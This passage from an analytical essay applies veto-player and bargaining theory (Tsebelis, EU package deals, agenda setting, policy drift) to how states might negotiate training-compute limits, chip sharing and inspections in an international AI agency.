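A state may also refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one. A review of Tsebelis's book published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, compares a veto to a property right, which its owner is not obliged to sell. Chen and Ordeshook (1998), in *Veto games*, analysed a committee whose members take turns to make proposals and can all veto them. A member accepts a proposal only if it is at least as good as waiting. If the member's losses are proportional to distance and its own turn comes next, it accepts *p* when

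*D*(*p*) ≤ (1 − *δ*)*D*(*q*) + *δD*(*p*′)

Here *D* is the distance from the member's ideal point, *p*′ is the rule it expects on its own turn, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. If the state at 5 faces a status quo of 10, has a *δ* of 0.9, and expects a rule of 6.5 on its turn, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85, so it accepts nothing above 6.85. It would veto a rule of 7, although 7 is three points closer to its ideal than the status quo.

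In Chen and Ordeshook's equilibrium, nobody uses the veto. The first proposer knows what each member will accept, offers just enough, and gets immediate agreement. The absorbed state's bargaining power changes the content of the rule but doesn't delay its adoption. Real governments have to guess how long the others will wait, and one that guessed wrong might offer 7, be rejected, and have to bargain for another round.

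Finally, a state may block a decision because of an unrelated dispute, as Thatcher threatened to do over Britain's budget rebate. Merkel describes how local politics can have a similar effect in the Bundesrat. Coalition partners in some German states agreed that their state would abstain there whenever they disagreed, and sometimes threatened to leave the coalition during the negotiations. Because a bill that needs the chamber's approval must win a majority of all its votes, each abstention had the same effect as a vote against. Under consensus, by contrast, a state that wanted to use an AI rule as leverage in a trade dispute would have to object openly.

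## Package deals across several issues

Thatcher tied European Community business to Britain's budget rebate in order to force a concession. Governments can also link issues so that both sides gain, settling two disputes that would each stay deadlocked if negotiated separately.

### Two issues on one plane

Suppose an agency decides both how strict the training limits are and how widely developers share AI technology across borders, from 0 (they share nothing) to 10 (they share everything). Each issue is one axis of what political scientists call a multidimensional policy space. A lenient state with strong AI companies wants loose limits and little sharing, so its ideal point is (2, 2). A strict state whose companies lag behind wants tight limits and wide sharing, so its ideal point is (8, 8). The status quo is (2, 8), with loose limits and wide sharing. Each state has what it wants on one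 issue and is 6 points away on the other.

If a state's ideal point is (*a*, *b*), its distance from a rule (*x*, *y*) is

*D* = √[(*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)²]

| Rule (strictness, sharing) | Lenient state's distance | Strict state's distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8), the status quo | 6 | 6 |
| (5, 8), tighter limits only | 6.7 | 3 |
| (2, 5), less sharing only | 3 | 6.7 |
| (5, 5), both changes together | 4.2 | 4.2 |

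The lenient state would veto any change to the limits alone, and the strict state would veto any change to sharing alone, but both gain from a package that combines the two.

This gain depends on how states add up their losses. Straight-line distance treats one gap of 6 as worse than two gaps of 3, because 6² is 36 and 3² + 3² is 18. If each state simply added its gaps on the two issues, its total would be 6 both before and after the deal, and the package would achieve nothing. A trade would then work only if the states had different priorities. If the lenient state gives sharing three times the weight of limits, and the strict state does the reverse, the deal cuts each state's weighted total from 18 to 12.

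With straight-line distances, the core of two veto players on a plane is the segment joining their ideal points. From anywhere else, a move to the nearest point on the segment brings the rule closer to both. The point (5, 5) lies on the segment, so once the states adopt it, no further change can benefit both. They could also have settled on any other point on the segment between about (3.8, 3.8) and (6.2, 6.2), so they would have to bargain over which one to choose.

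A third veto player that is not absorbed usually widens the core to a triangle. Suppose the third player is a country that uses AI but develops little of it, and wants loose limits and wide sharing. Its ideal point is (2, 8), so it vetoes every change to the status quo. The triangle covers 18 per cent of all possible rules. Tsebelis uses such a triangle to explain why President Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed. The status quo lay between the positions of the president, the House and the Senate, which left room only for small changes. Without the president's veto, the two chambers could have changed the status quo significantly.

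MIRI's two-member Council could therefore nearly always find a package that improved on the status quo for both states, an advantage that a single scale does not show. The improvement might be tiny, however. A move from (4, 6) to (5, 5), for instance, cuts each state's distance only from 4.5 to 4.2.

### When linkage helps and when it does harm

*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes issue linkage as a framework in which countries commit to negotiating two issues jointly. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) observes that in most of the well-known attempts, a government had used its power over one issue to get its way on another. It draws on the economics of exchange to add a second motive, mutual gain. If each of two agreements favours a different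 country, both countries may sign the pair even though neither would sign only the agreement that favours the other.

Linkage does not always help. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines the effects of adding or subtracting issues and parties. An added issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, which is the winset if the status quo stays in force without a deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let one side gain at the other's expense.

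Whether a package deal is possible depends largely on how the states' preferences line up. Suppose the strict state fears the spread of AI and wants little sharing, so its ideal point is (8, 2), while the lenient state wants wide sharing and its ideal point is (2, 8). They are still 6 points apart on each issue, but the status quo of (2, 8) now gives the lenient state everything it wants, so no package of limits and sharing can make it better off.

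Adding an issue can also prevent a deal that states would otherwise accept. Suppose the status quo is (2, 5) and two states have ideal points at (6, 2) and (8, 8). If they tighten the limits to 7 and leave sharing alone, their distances from the policy fall from 5 and 6.7 to 3.2 each. But if the second state insists that sharing must also rise to 8, the first state's distance increases from 5 to 6.1, and it refuses. The two could still agree by dropping the question of sharing, so the deal fails only if the second state holds to its demand, perhaps because it wrongly expects the first to give way. Sebenius adds that larger agendas bring complexity, transaction costs and unforeseen connections between issues.

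### Vote trading in the European Union

The European Union has the best records for testing whether governments make such trades. The European Commission drafts laws, and ministers from the member states decide on them in the Council, often jointly with the European Parliament. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, König and Junge (2009) set out to explain why EU lawmakers had adopted more than 90 per cent of the Commission's proposals over several decades, even as more states joined and the Parliament gained a veto.

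König and Junge studied 48 proposals, mostly contested ones, from around 2000. Experts had placed each of the 15 governments on a scale from 0 to 100 for every disputed issue, and had estimated how much each government cared about it. König and Junge predicted that a government would vote for a proposal if it was closer to that government's ideal point than the status quo was, and checked their predictions against the Council's minutes. The predictions were wrong for 23.6 per cent of the votes, nearly always because a government supported a proposal that it was expected to oppose. Governments voted No only 14 times in 719 votes. On the 16 proposals that required unanimity, they predicted 47 refusals, any one of which would have blocked a law, but no government refused.

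Part of the explanation is that the Commission tended to propose changes in a direction most governments favoured. To see whether trading could explain the rest, König and Junge simulated bundles of up to ten proposals, drawn either from one policy area or from one period. They drew 1,000 bundles of each size and checked whether each government would gain from the bundle. Predicted support rose quickly as they linked more proposals. When they replaced the real positions with random ones, support stayed roughly constant as the bundles grew.

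A simple example explains the contrast with random positions. Suppose a government gains from three proposals in four, loses from the fourth, and every gain or loss is the same size. It will come out ahead on a random bundle of nine about 95 per cent of the time. If it gains from only half of the proposals, its chance is 50 per cent, the same as for a single proposal. Large bundles therefore produce consensus where every member benefits from the typical proposal. An AI agency that mostly tightened limits on two or three countries' companies would not meet that condition. The simulation also shows only that beneficial trades existed, and König and Junge do not claim to have observed any.

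*Levels of Linkage* disputes their explanation, using 70 proposals from the same dataset and 146 interviews with national representatives. No government voted against 58 of the proposals, although only 25 required consensus. Consensus was more likely when governments with opposing interests cared most about different issues within the same proposal. Opportunities to trade votes across proposals did not explain the pattern. The representatives described trades between laws as rare and often destructive. Germany, for example, helped Britain block a directive on temporary workers in return for support on another matter. *Levels of Linkage* acknowledges that representatives may not know of deals their superiors make, or may prefer not to admit voting against their own ministry's interests.

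Trades within a single EU law were routine. When the EU opened up trade in services, the more liberal governments gave up the legal principle they had wanted, and in return the protectionist ones let the Commission check national laws for barriers. Negotiators can sometimes create a second issue when they begin with only one. When governments negotiated a law on industrial chemicals, they disagreed over whether companies must replace dangerous substances or could keep using them under adequate control. The government chairing the Council divided the dispute into parts. Adequate control became the general rule, but companies had to replace the most toxic substances on a special list.

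Kardasheva (2009), in *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making*, looked for written evidence of actual deals between the Council and the Parliament on 1,465 proposals completed between May 1999 and April 2007. Negotiators decided 244 of them through packages, which is 17 per cent of the total and 25 per cent of the 973 that the Parliament had tried to amend. For 78 proposals, the trade took place within a single text. The other 166 belonged to bundles of several proposals. These bundles do not necessarily contradict *Levels of Linkage*. Each contained at least two proposals, so there were probably no more than 83 bundles. Negotiators also settled the proposals in each bundle at the same time, which made it harder to collect the benefits of one and then vote against the next.

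The odds of a package deal were about seven times as high for proposals that spent EU money as for purely administrative ones. They were about 40 per cent lower when the Council and the Parliament attached equal importance to a proposal, which fits the theory that trades depend on different priorities. A later article, *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics* (Kardasheva 2013), finds that the Parliament used package deals to extend its influence over spending policies. The Council and the Parliament have to legislate together year after year, and states in a new agency would lack that history.

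### What states could trade over AI

Chip exports and inspection look like the most promising issues to combine in a deal. A state that wants advanced chips could accept inspectors, and a state that sells chips could insist that buyers keep them where inspectors can count them. MIRI's draft requires this for larger clusters. Trading chips for tighter training limits would be riskier without inspection, because every shipment would make the limits easier to break.

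Access to models is harder to value in a trade. A developer can let foreigners use a model through a remote service or hand over its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Remote access is easy to cut off, so a state that wants independence may not concede much for it. Handing over the weights is irreversible and may alarm the states that care most about limits, if they fear that others will remove a model's safeguards. Those states would then resemble the strict state at (8, 2), with which a trade of limits for sharing fails.

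Giving up inspections in exchange for stricter limits is a poor trade. A state worried about its commercial secrets might accept a limit of 7 if inspectors stayed out of its data centres, but the other side would have no way of knowing whether that state kept to the limit. The states could instead keep inspections and negotiate how they work, exchanging better protection of secrets for tighter limits.

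Capacity building, such as training officials or paying for computing power, suits countries with few AI developers of their own. A limit on very large training runs would barely affect them, and they may value the help highly. Kardasheva's finding that spending proposals attract packages is encouraging here. WAICO has capacity building in its mandate but no training limit to exchange it for. Neither the United States nor China would concede much to the other in return for courses for officials.

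States that could not agree on one training limit might also copy the chemicals deal by setting a loose general threshold and a much lower one for models trained on, for example, data about dangerous pathogens. The lenient state would protect most of its industry, and the strict state would get tight rules where it saw the greatest danger.

### Delivery, ministries and revision

The parts of a package are seldom delivered at the same time. A training limit binds from the first day, while chips may take years to deliver. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that whoever moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and must trust the other side. One representative interviewed for *Levels of Linkage* called political support "a currency which is easily devalued". In a case Kardasheva describes, the Council promised the European Parliament that the two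 would work closely on later justice laws if the Parliament supported a directive on the retention of communications data. When those laws came up, the Council refused to honour the promise.

Negotiators can put the whole package into one text and adopt it in a single decision, much as members of the World Trade Organization do in their negotiating rounds. A state then can't accept one half and vote down the other, but it can still fail to deliver later. Delivery in instalments limits the damage, because an exporter that ships a tenth of the chips after each successful inspection risks only a tenth at a time. Instalments don't work for model weights, which a state either has or does not have.

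Another difficulty is that governments divide these subjects among ministries. A trade ministry may control chip exports, while defence officials worry about inspections and a development ministry pays for capacity building. *Levels of Linkage* finds that this division obstructs trades in the EU because each ministry writes the negotiating instructions for its own field and its minister votes on the laws in that field. An agriculture minister has little reason to accept a bad farm law because the government won something on transport. Leaders can overrule their ministries, and the representatives said that trades across laws did happen when the stakes were high. Kardasheva likewise found that the odds of a package were about four times as high when party leaders in the Parliament took part. Presidents and prime ministers might therefore settle a large package in an AI agency's founding treaty,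 but they are unlikely to meet each time a threshold needs adjusting.

Yet thresholds will need adjusting as the technology changes quickly, and this is the task for which packages work worst. Suppose the two states have agreed on (5, 5), and better algorithms then weaken the training limit until it has the effect of a 3, so that the rule in practice is (3, 5). The lenient state's distance has fallen from 4.2 to 3.2, while the strict state's has risen to 5.8. The strict state asks to restore the limit to 5, and the lenient state refuses because it would lose its gain. In exchange for the old limit, the strict state would have to let sharing fall to 3, but at (5, 3) neither state would be better off than under the weakened rule. Some smaller deals remain, such as (4, 4), but the winset has shrunk from about 20 per cent of all possible rules at the first negotiation to about 1 per cent.

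Reopening a package may also take longer than revising a single rule. *Time is of the essence* (Kirpsza, 2022) analysed 599 controversial EU laws proposed and adopted between 1999 and 2009. It found that trades within one proposal sped up decisions, while bundling several proposals slowed them down. An agency would therefore do better to keep related issues, such as chips and inspections, in one text than to make its training limit depend on several separate agreements.

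The states could also try to avoid reopening the package by agreeing on how capable a permitted model may be and letting technical staff recalculate the FLOP threshold as algorithms improve. The lenient state would probably ask for something in return, because with a fixed threshold it could expect looser limits on capability over time without conceding anything.

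## Who writes the proposal when everyone must agree

In the first negotiation over training limits and sharing, the two states could have settled on any package between about (3.8, 3.8) and (6.2, 6.2). If the lenient state can make a single final offer, it will choose (3.8, 3.8), the package closest to its ideal that the strict state will accept. If the strict state makes the offer, it will choose (6.2, 6.2). Political scientists call the actor who chooses the proposal an agenda setter. The agenda setter may be one of the veto players, or a chairperson or secretariat with no vote.

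### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) models local bodies, such as school boards, that put a budget to a referendum. Voters can accept the board's figure or reject it and get a fallback that the law fixes in advance, but they cannot propose a figure themselves. In the model, the board wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want, and holds only one referendum.

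Suppose the median voter would like to spend $100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is zero, the board can get $200, because that is no worse for this voter than having no schools. If the fall-back is $80, the board can get only $120, and if it is $100 or more, the board can get no increase. Voters may therefore be better off when the board can levy some tax without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". They saw a way to test the model in Oregon, where a school district's fall-back was a base figure, related to its spending in 1916, that grew by 6 per cent a year. A district with a base of $10,000 would have had a fall-back of about $371,000 by 1978, whatever it had spent the year before.

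The agenda setter gets the rule in the winset closest to its own ideal point on the scale of strictness. The results below are for veto players at 2 and 8.

| Status quo | Winset | State at 2 proposes | Secretariat at 7 proposes | State at 8 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 8.5 | 7.5 to 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 5 | empty | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

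*Where the result is an end point of the winset, the actual rule lies just inside it.*

The choice of proposer moves the rule by up to two points if the status quo is 10, by half a point if it is 8.5, and not at all if it is 5. Tsebelis states more generally that agenda setting matters less as policy stability rises, and that who controls the agenda makes no difference where no change is possible. The right to propose would therefore matter least in a council whose members' preferences are far apart.

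The right to propose also complicates the earlier result that adding a veto player never makes change easier. Gehlbach and Malesky (2007) point out in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* that the winset cannot grow when a veto player joins, but the rule chosen from it may lie further from the status quo if the newcomer becomes the agenda setter. If the status quo is 0 and the lenient state decides alone, it moves the rule to 2. If the strict state gains a veto and the right to propose, it moves the rule to 4. When the status quo is 10, giving the strict state these powers reduces the change, because the lenient state alone would move the rule to 2, while the strict state moves it only to 8.

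Gehlbach and Malesky tested this on economic reform in 24 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Countries with more veto players reformed more while the economy was still largely socialist and most politicians wanted to move away from socialism, but reformed less after the first reforms. The pattern fits the model, though they acknowledge that it was often unclear who controlled the agenda. They conclude that dispersed power can promote reform if the agenda setter is whoever wants the most change. The drafters of an AI treaty would find this advice hard to follow, because they would have to name the proposer before they knew whether the rules would turn out too loose or too strict.

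### The European Parliament as a conditional agenda setter

For its first decades, the European Parliament could give only non-binding opinions on most laws. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced a "cooperation procedure". Tsebelis argued in a 1994 article that this procedure made the Parliament a conditional agenda setter. He wrote that the Parliament could make proposals that, with the Commission's support, were "easier to accept than to modify" (quoted in Koenig and Poeter 2001).

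After the Council of Ministers had agreed on a first version of a law, the Parliament could propose amendments, and the Commission decided which of them to include in a revised text. The Council could then adopt that text by qualified majority or change it unanimously. If it did neither, the status quo remained.

Suppose seven governments with one vote each have ideal points at 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale of European integration. The status quo is 0, and the Parliament's ideal is 9. Adopting the Parliament's proposal takes five votes, but amending it takes all seven. The Parliament therefore needs the vote of the government at 3, which prefers anything between 0 and 6 to the status quo. If the Commission agrees, the Parliament can propose 5.9, and the five governments from 3 to 7 will vote for it. The five governments from 0 to 5 would prefer 5, but they cannot amend the proposal because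 the governments at 6 and 7 refuse. If five votes were enough to amend it, they would cut it to 5.

The Parliament had this power only if the Commission backed its amendments and a qualified majority preferred them both to the status quo and to anything the governments could agree on unanimously. The Parliament also needed a majority of all its members to propose an amendment, so absences counted against it. Tsebelis calculates that with a quarter of the members away, an amendment needed two-thirds of those present, and with half away it needed all of them. The Parliament's leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays.

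The economist Peter Moser objected in 1996 that this account starts too late in the procedure. The Commission writes the first draft and later decides which amendments to include. If it knows what every government will accept, its first draft can be the acceptable text it likes best. It will then have no reason to back an amendment that would lead to a different result, unless circumstances have changed since. Moser concluded that the Parliament had no role except in the second round.

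Tsebelis (1996), in *More on the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, replied that Moser's result depended on assuming a single issue and complete information. He also said Moser had misunderstood Article 189a(1) of the Maastricht Treaty, which required unanimity whenever the Council amended a Commission proposal. That rule applied in the first round too, so the Parliament could gain by persuading the Commission to adopt its amendments early. He cited thousands of parliamentary amendments, most of which the other institutions had accepted in the first round.

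These amendments are strong evidence against Moser's prediction, but they do not show how much influence the Parliament had. Some may have been minor, and the Commission may have wanted others anyway. The complaint about a single issue is also awkward for Tsebelis, because Rasmussen (2000), in *Institutional Games Rational Actors Play*, lists his 1994 article with Moser's among those using a one-dimensional scale. According to Rasmussen, scholars still disagreed about whether each treaty reform had increased the Parliament's power, but they agreed that it had a much larger role than when it could only give opinions.

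### When acceptance also needs unanimity

If all seven governments had to accept the Parliament's text, the government at 0 would reject every proposal and the status quo would survive. The Parliament had an advantage because accepting its text took five votes and amending it took seven, a difference that disappears in a council that decides everything by consensus.

A drafter can still choose among the texts that everyone would accept, if nobody can amend its choice. In the European Union's conciliation committee, equal delegations from the Council and the Parliament write a joint text that the two institutions can only accept or reject. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) attribute conditional agenda-setting power to the committee for this reason. A drafter has much less influence when others can rewrite the draft. Tsebelis recounts that congressional committees considered so many contradictory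 changes to Clinton's health care plan that nothing was left of the original draft.

The European Union's attempt at a constitution lies between these cases. A Convention under the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wrote the draft, but every government had to accept the final treaty and could demand changes. Tsebelis calculates that the draft would have let 22.5 per cent of all possible combinations of the 25 governments pass a decision, compared with 3.6 per cent under the Treaty of Nice. Spain and Poland vetoed the draft in 2003. Under Nice they had 27 votes each, only two fewer than Germany, which had about twice the population of either. In 2004, after Spain elected a new government, the governments agreed on a revised text that would have let 10.1 per cent of combinations pass a decision. Tsebelis calls this roughly an even split, although on his own measure it is only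 about a third of the way from Nice to the draft.

The Convention probably influenced the terms of the bargain, but it could not force governments to agree. Koenig and Finke (2007) think it reasonable to assume that the Treaty of Nice lay inside the unanimity core of the 15 older members. If it did, no draft could have won the agreement of all 15 until a government changed its position or received something in return. They add that drafting by a convention increases the risk that a treaty will fail at ratification, as the Constitutional Treaty did in the French and Dutch referendums.

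Vetoes also protect states from an agenda setter who keeps making new proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a setter who adapts each proposal to the result of the previous vote. When there are enough possible policies, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters foresee what she will do. A state with a veto can prevent this by rejecting every proposal, which keeps the original rule in place.

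Control over information can matter more than drafting the proposal. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) let the proposer choose a test whose result the veto player will see. They find that the proposer can do as well as possible either by providing no information or by using a test with two results.

Suppose the current rule is 5, and a secretariat and the strict state both want 8. The lenient state would want 8 if current models are dangerous and 2 if they are harmless, and it thinks the two equally likely. It minimises the expected squared distance from the right rule, so without a test its ideal is 5 and it refuses any change. With a perfectly accurate test, it would accept 8 half the time. The secretariat can do better with a test that flags all dangerous models and a third of harmless ones. When a model is flagged, the probability of danger is 75 per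 cent and the lenient state's ideal rises to 6.5. Since 5 and 8 are equally far from 6.5, the state is just willing to accept 8. The secretariat therefore gets 8 two-thirds of the time, even though the state knows the test's false alarm rate.

A drafter who is unsure what the others will accept can offer them a choice. Suppose the current rule is 0, the strict state is drafting, and the lenient state's ideal could be either 2 or 7. The strict state can offer both 4 and 8. A lenient state at 2 would take 4, and one at 7 would take 8. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that when the danger of a veto is large enough, the proposer does best by offering every option between the status quo and its own ideal, and the veto player then often gets exactly what it wants.

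Finally, a drafter can choose when to act. If the rule is 5, a secretariat gains nothing by proposing a change now, but it can keep a text ready until an accident or an election changes one state's position. It may also be able to make states less satisfied with the present rule. *Constitutional agenda-setting through discretion in rule interpretation* argues that the European Parliament gained power this way in the Treaty of Amsterdam, although only governments could amend the treaties. The existing rules were incomplete, and the Parliament interpreted them to its own advantage and threatened not to cooperate unless the governments accepted its reading.

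### Who should propose in an AI agency

If the states themselves make the proposals, nobody has a monopoly on proposing, so Romer and Rosenthal's first condition fails. The strict state can answer an offer of 6 with a demand for 8. A rotating chair with the sole right to propose would have a temporary monopoly, but the other state could wait for its turn. Suppose the status quo is 10, the lenient state holds the chair, and the strict state expects to obtain 8 when it takes over. If the strict state gives the next round 0.9 times the weight of the present one, then by Chen and Ordeshook's formula it will accept nothing below 7.8, and the lenient state loses almost all its advantage as chair. States also have a reason to hide what they would accept, so whoever drafts the proposal may not know where the winset ends.

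A technical secretariat could meet the monopoly condition if the treaty gave it the sole right to propose, as the European Commission has for most laws. With a status quo of 10, it could propose 7, and the two states could not agree on an amendment because one would want a lower number and the other a higher one. But the lenient state could reject 7 and wait for a proposal closer to 6. The secretariat would need a way to commit to a single offer, which is difficult for a permanent body whose job is to keep the rules up to date.

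The secretariat would also lack the Parliament's old advantage as long as its proposals needed unanimous acceptance. An agency could recreate that advantage by letting members accept the secretariat's proposals by a two-thirds vote, the majority WAICO can fall back on, and requiring unanimity to amend them. This would make technical revisions easier, but the United States and China would both lose the power to veto them. MIRI's draft instead lets its technical body change most definitions unless the Council objects.

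Scher and colleagues also suggest that many numerical details might stay out of the treaty. They cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency settled inspection details with each country separately. An AI secretariat negotiating this way would deal with one state at a time, and a refusal would hold up only that state's arrangements. This works for inspection procedures but not for a training limit, which has to be the same for every state.

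The secretariat's control over information would be weakest against the states with the most AI expertise. The United States and China could repeat its tests or run better ones. A state with few AI researchers might be unable to tell whether a proposed safeguard would work. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) studies a version of Romer and Rosenthal's model in which some policies may not be viable and the actor with the veto may be unable to evaluate them. A state with little expertise might reject a good proposal because it could not distinguish the proposal from one that served only the proposer.

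Under a third arrangement, a scientific panel would monitor AI, and the council would have to vote whenever the panel found that a rule had become outdated. The panel would then control the timing of votes, and a government could no longer keep an awkward subject off the agenda. But the panel would not meet the monopoly condition unless its finding also determined the text of the proposal. If states wrote the proposal after the finding, they would again have to bargain over 6 and 8.

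The treaty could instead attach a formula to the finding. For example, if the panel found that better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given capability, the council would have to vote on halving the training limit, with no amendments allowed. The panel's estimate would then largely determine the proposal. Disagreement within the panel need not make its proposals erratic. Tsebelis reports that a group deciding by majority makes an offer close to the one a single person at its centre would make, provided its members can hold one another to their agreements.

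Such a formula meets Romer and Rosenthal's conditions of one proposer and no amendments, but it cannot search the winset for a rule that both states would accept. If algorithmic progress has weakened a limit from 5 to 3, the formula proposes a return to 5, which the state at 2 rejects. The panel might still change that state's mind about the danger. If it doesn't, the vote under a consensus rule only makes the lenient state object in public.

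## Fixed rules, changing technology and the effect of the default

When the lenient state refuses to restore a weakened training limit from 3 to 5, the old text stays in force and the limit keeps getting weaker in practice. Political scientists call this policy drift, which means that a rule's effect changes with circumstances while its text stays the same. The veto helps the lenient state only because the treaty keeps the old text when members disagree. If the treaty made the limit expire or tighten automatically, the same veto would protect that outcome instead.

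### How fast a training limit weakens

Scher and colleagues assume, based on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run at the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore reach a capability that once took 27 times as much computation.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by finding the models that reached each capability level with the least computation and averaging the trends. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives no single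 new rate and notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a run at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP equals after three years | Limit that would keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3-fold (MIRI's draft) | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
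| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.25 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At Ho's best guess, a permitted run would match one ten times that size after three years.

Lowering the limit would not fix the rule unless inspectors also watched smaller clusters. At the tenfold rate, the limit would have to fall to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. Sixteen top-grade chips, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, need about a week for 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and could finish a run of 10<sup>21</sup> in about 17 hours. If the permitted cluster also shrank tenfold a year, after two years it would have about the power of an ordinary home computer.

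All these rates are uncertain. Companies seldom disclose how much computation they use, and benchmarks go out of date quickly, so researchers fit trend lines to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold this way, with a median of about 10-fold, and calls the method "quite unreliable".

The cap itself might also slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more computation the larger the training run. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about 6-fold in small experiments and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If progress generally works like this, developers who are not allowed to scale up will gain less from new algorithms. But the study extrapolates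 from experiments of at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. If so, under a cap they would look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

They could also use better data, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites an early case that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so developers would still have plenty of strong models to learn from under a treaty. MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason, and if the restriction worked, the limit would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. Progress can also come in jumps.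 Ho's 2024 study credited the transformer alone with a sevenfold saving in computation, equal to about two years of normal progress.

### Delegating the correction

Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, ask whether legislators who cannot agree on a policy might still agree to let someone else set it. In their model, two pivotal members on opposite sides must both consent to any new law. The outcome *x* depends on the policy *p* and on outside circumstances *ω*:

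*x* = *p* + *ω*

In the first of two periods, *ω* is zero. In the second, it is +*γ* or −*γ* with equal probability, and everyone can see which. Each member's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal point.

Put the pivotal members at 2 and 8, the rule at 5, and let *γ* be 2. The outcome is 5 in the first period and either 3 or 7 in the second. Both members would gain from a promise to correct the drift, but whichever of them the drift favoured would break it. The lenient member expects a loss of 9 in the first period and 13 in the second (the average of 1 and 25), or 22 in total. If an agency whose ideal is 5 can adjust the policy alone, the outcome stays at 5 and the total falls to 18. The strict member gains just as much. With pivotal members at *l* and *r* and an existing rule *s*, both will delegate to any agency with an ideal point between

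*r* − √[(*r* − *s*)² + *γ*²/2] and *l* + √[(*s* − *l*)² + *γ*²/2]

which here means between about 4.7 and 5.3. The arrangement lasts because neither member can take the power back without the other's consent. The rule that prevented them from correcting the drift themselves now protects the agency that does it for them.

Drift in AI is more predictable, since algorithms improve and a fixed limit becomes looser. Suppose both states know that a limit of 5 will have the effect of a 3 in the second period. The lenient state now expects to gain from the drift. Its total loss without delegation is only 10, so it rejects an agency that would keep the effect at 5. It would accept an agency with an ideal of up to about 4.2, and the strict state, which faces a loss of 34 without delegation, would accept one from about 3.9 upwards. They could therefore agree on an agency at 4. Delegation is still possible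 when drift is predictable, but the lenient state gets a looser target in exchange. Even this deal depends on squared losses, which make two moderate deviations from a state's ideal better than a small one and a large one. If losses were proportional to distance, neither state would gain from the deal.

Callander and Krehbiel find that legislators seldom remove drift completely. When they can restrict the agency's choices, the member who writes the bill uses the restrictions to move the outcome toward its own preference. MIRI's technical body has a more basic problem, because each Council member can veto its decisions. The lenient state could block an attempt to restore a drifting limit, so the body lacks the protection that makes delegation work in the model.

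### Refusing a rule one currently wants

A state may also refuse a change it wants now because it might be unable to reverse it later. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study two players who repeatedly choose between two policies. Their preferences shift in every period, both must agree to any change, and the policy they adopt becomes the next status quo.

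Suppose the training limit is 3 and an accident makes the lenient state want 6 this year, though it expects to want 2 again from next year on. Moving to 6 would bring the limit 3 points closer to the lenient state's ideal this year. But the strict state at 8 would then veto a return, leaving the limit 4 points from the lenient state's ideal in each later year instead of 1. If the lenient state gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the one before, its loss over the next two years alone is 5.1 points, more than the 3 it gains this year. It therefore votes against a limit that it currently prefers. It would have accepted a tightening that lapsed after one year.

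The strict state may likewise agree that a medical project is safe but refuse to relax the limit for it, because the lenient state might later block the limit's return. These fears reinforce each other, because if both states expect to disagree often, the rule in force will last longer, and each has more reason to defend the rule it prefers. In a numerical example by Dziuda and Loeper, the players' preferences differ 34 per cent of the time, but their votes differ 77 per cent of the time. Sufficiently patient players can deadlock completely even if they want nearly the same thing.

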